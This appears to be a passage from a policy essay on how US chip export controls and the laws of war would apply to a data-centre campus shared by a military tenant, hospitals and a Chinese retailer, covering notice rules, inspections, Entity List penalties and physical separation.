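Cloud companies already build separate power and cooling into their availability zones, and Amazon's self-contained modules for the Pentagon provide them on a smaller scale. The defender's duty to take feasible precautions may sometimes require such separation, but no rule explicitly requires it for data centres. The export rule depends only on the network, so an operator could give each building its own substation and still run a linked data centre.

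Outside checks under export controls have weakened since November, when the data-centre programme that included inspections ended. The Federal Register terms for H200 sales to China also leave it to the buyer to keep unauthorised users out. No inspectorate checks data centres for a wartime enemy. A neutral inspectorate could compare leases with serial numbers in the three civilian buildings if the host let it in, but it would miss a military account in the name of a front company.

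American rules on notice are stricter. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) and Jones Day both report that a supplier shipping advanced chips without a licence must warn the buyer that using them above the limit for restricted companies will require one. The abolished programme went further, requiring companies approved to build worldwide to give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building data centres in new ones. Advance notice works for hardware, but an operator can reassign computing in minutes. A hard cap on the retailer's account would be more reliable than a notice, and easier to audit. The equivalent for the military tenant would be a technical block on running its work outside its own building, but an enemy would have to take the host's word that the block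 was on.

Export penalties can fall on a whole company. On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms to the Entity List. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, such firms may now struggle to get even spare parts from the United States. If the invented operator were listed because the retailer had secretly exceeded 757 chips, the hospitals would also lose their supply of new chips and parts. A partial exemption would need a narrower penalty, such as a deadline for cutting back the retailer's use, with listing available if that failed.

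In war, a breach opens the building to attack. If military intelligence moved some of its work into a hospital's building, the hospital could lose its servers without knowing about the move. The rule for listed cultural property is a milder model because it normally requires a warning and a reasonable time to end the breach before an attack. On the campus, the host would have to move the work back to the declared military building, where the enemy could lawfully strike it. The army would probably rather send it to the backup site abroad.

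Neither enforcer has much reason to enforce the other's limits. Washington would not punish the operator for letting the host's army into a hospital building, and the neighbour's air force does not care how many chips a Chinese shop rents. The United States could link the two sets of rules by requiring the operator of a shared campus to keep military tenants in a separate building as a condition of its chip licence. The November rule sets no such condition, and Washington may not want to impose one on friendly armies that use American clouds for the same reasons the Pentagon does.
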